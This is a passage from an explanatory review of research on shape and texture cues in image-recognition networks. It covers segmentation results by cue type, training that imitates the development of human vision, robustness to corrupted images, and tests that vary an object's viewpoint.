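All the networks then labelled ordinary images, in greyscale if they had trained without colour. The score, in per cent, is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over classes. Cityscapes contains real street scenes, CARLA simulated ones, and PASCAL Context varied photographs. The last two columns are for convolutional networks.

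| Cues in the training images | Cityscapes, convolutional | Cityscapes, transformer | CARLA | PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3 | Not reported | 15.6 | 4.9 |
| Contours | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Texture and brightness | 17.9 | 29.0 | 46.1 | 18.4 |
| Texture and full colour | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Shape and brightness | 27.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
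| Shape and full colour | 42.2 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Shape, texture and brightness | 64.2 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| All cues | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 45.5 |

Networks trained on shape with full colour reached 65% to 81% of the score of networks trained on all cues, although they had never seen ordinary textures. In greyscale, networks trained on shape scored 10 points higher than those trained on texture on Cityscapes, but 9 points lower on CARLA, a simulator that uses a small number of distinctive textures. Shape helped most at the borders between regions. On Cityscapes with full colour, the network trained on shape labelled 56.5% of border pixels correctly, compared with 37.2% for the one trained on texture.

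The table also shows that colour and texture can partly replace each other. Adding hue and saturation to shape and brightness raised the convolutional network's score on Cityscapes by 14.4 points, but by only 1.0 when texture was already present. The interaction is therefore about −13 points, and it is also negative in log-odds. The other three columns show the same pattern. Someone who only removed colour from ordinary images would find a loss of at most 2 points and might conclude that colour hardly matters.

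A weakness of this comparison is that the networks trained without texture had to label textured images, so full colour may have helped them cope with the unfamiliar surfaces rather than identify the objects.

The results for contours show how much such a mismatch can matter. A network trained on contour drawings alone scored only 13.4% on Cityscapes photographs. When Mütze and colleagues also turned the test images into contour drawings, the score rose to 55.8%, above the 48.5% for shape with colour under equally matched conditions. The low contour scores in the table therefore arise because a network trained on drawings does badly on photographs, not because contours carry little information.

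### Training that imitates the development of sight

A newborn's vision is blurred, with little contrast or colour, and improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that improved in a similar way. They set the blur, contrast and colour at each stage of training using measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. To imitate low sensitivity to contrast, they broke each image down into patterns of different widths and removed the weakest ones.

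The table shows results for ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images. Lu and colleagues made three versions, which differ in how strong the early limits are and how long they last.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34 | Baseline (63.0%) |
| Developmental, favouring accuracy | 70 | +2.0 |
| Developmental, balanced | 83 | −4.3 |
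| Developmental, favouring shape | 90 | Not stated |

Shape bias thus came close to the human level, although the cue-conflict test has the faults described above. Lu and colleagues also tested models on scenes whose contents are arranged to form a hidden shape. The version favouring shape, trained on ImageNet, recognised 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for standard training and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images recognised only 14.3%, despite the high shape bias that this training produces. A high score on cue-conflict images therefore does not guarantee that a network recognises shapes in other settings.

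Contrast had the largest effect. Adding contrast development during training raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, while adding blur and colour together raised it to 44%. All three together gave 85%, close to the 83% expected if the gains simply added up. This shows little sign of an interaction, though each figure comes from a single trained network. Presenting the same conditions in random order gave a lower shape bias, so the order seems to matter as well as the variety.

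The balanced version was more robust in most of the tests. Lu and colleagues damaged images in 16 ways, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. When the damage was severe, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the standard one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor. It also better withstood small perturbations designed to cause errors. Under the strongest version of one common attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard version.

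The network had trained on blurred images, which partly explains its gains on blur. Its gains on noise and snow are stronger evidence of a general benefit, because it had not trained on either. But none of the tests turned the object or moved the camera around it, so the study doesn't show whether this training helps with changes in viewpoint.

### Cue tests from other viewpoints

No published experiment appears to measure shape bias separately for ordinary and unusual views. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their shape images may not capture an object's 3D form or how it changes with viewpoint.

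It's hard to predict what such an experiment would find. Rotating an object could reduce accuracy more for a network that relies on outline than for one that relies on texture. But people have a strong shape bias and still recognise rotated objects almost perfectly when they have enough time. A network that had learned an object's 3D form, and not just its usual outline, might do the same.

The closest experiment is in *3DB* (2021), the paper that introduced the testing tool of that name. The researchers covered eight 3D models with seven kinds of animal skin and rendered the 56 combinations in many poses and from many camera positions. On images that a small ResNet had classified correctly with the original surface, changing the surface lowered accuracy by 90% to 95%, so the preference for texture is not limited to images made by style transfer. A pitcher was a partial exception, because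 the network most often called it a vase, which has a similar shape.

The researchers combined all the poses, so these results do not show whether the new surfaces reduced accuracy more in some poses than in others. Separate figures for each pose might not show this either, because only 5% to 10% of the answers were still correct, which left accuracy little room to fall further in the harder poses. Leinberger's plastic objects do vary surface and viewpoint in combination, but they remove texture instead of making it conflict with shape.

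A suitable test would render each object with its own surface and with another object's surface, each from a canonical view and after rotation. Milder surface changes would keep accuracy well above the floor. Researchers should also report how often the network's answer matched the shape, the texture or neither in each of the four conditions, because the shape-bias ratio could rise after rotation only because the network had stopped recognising the texture.
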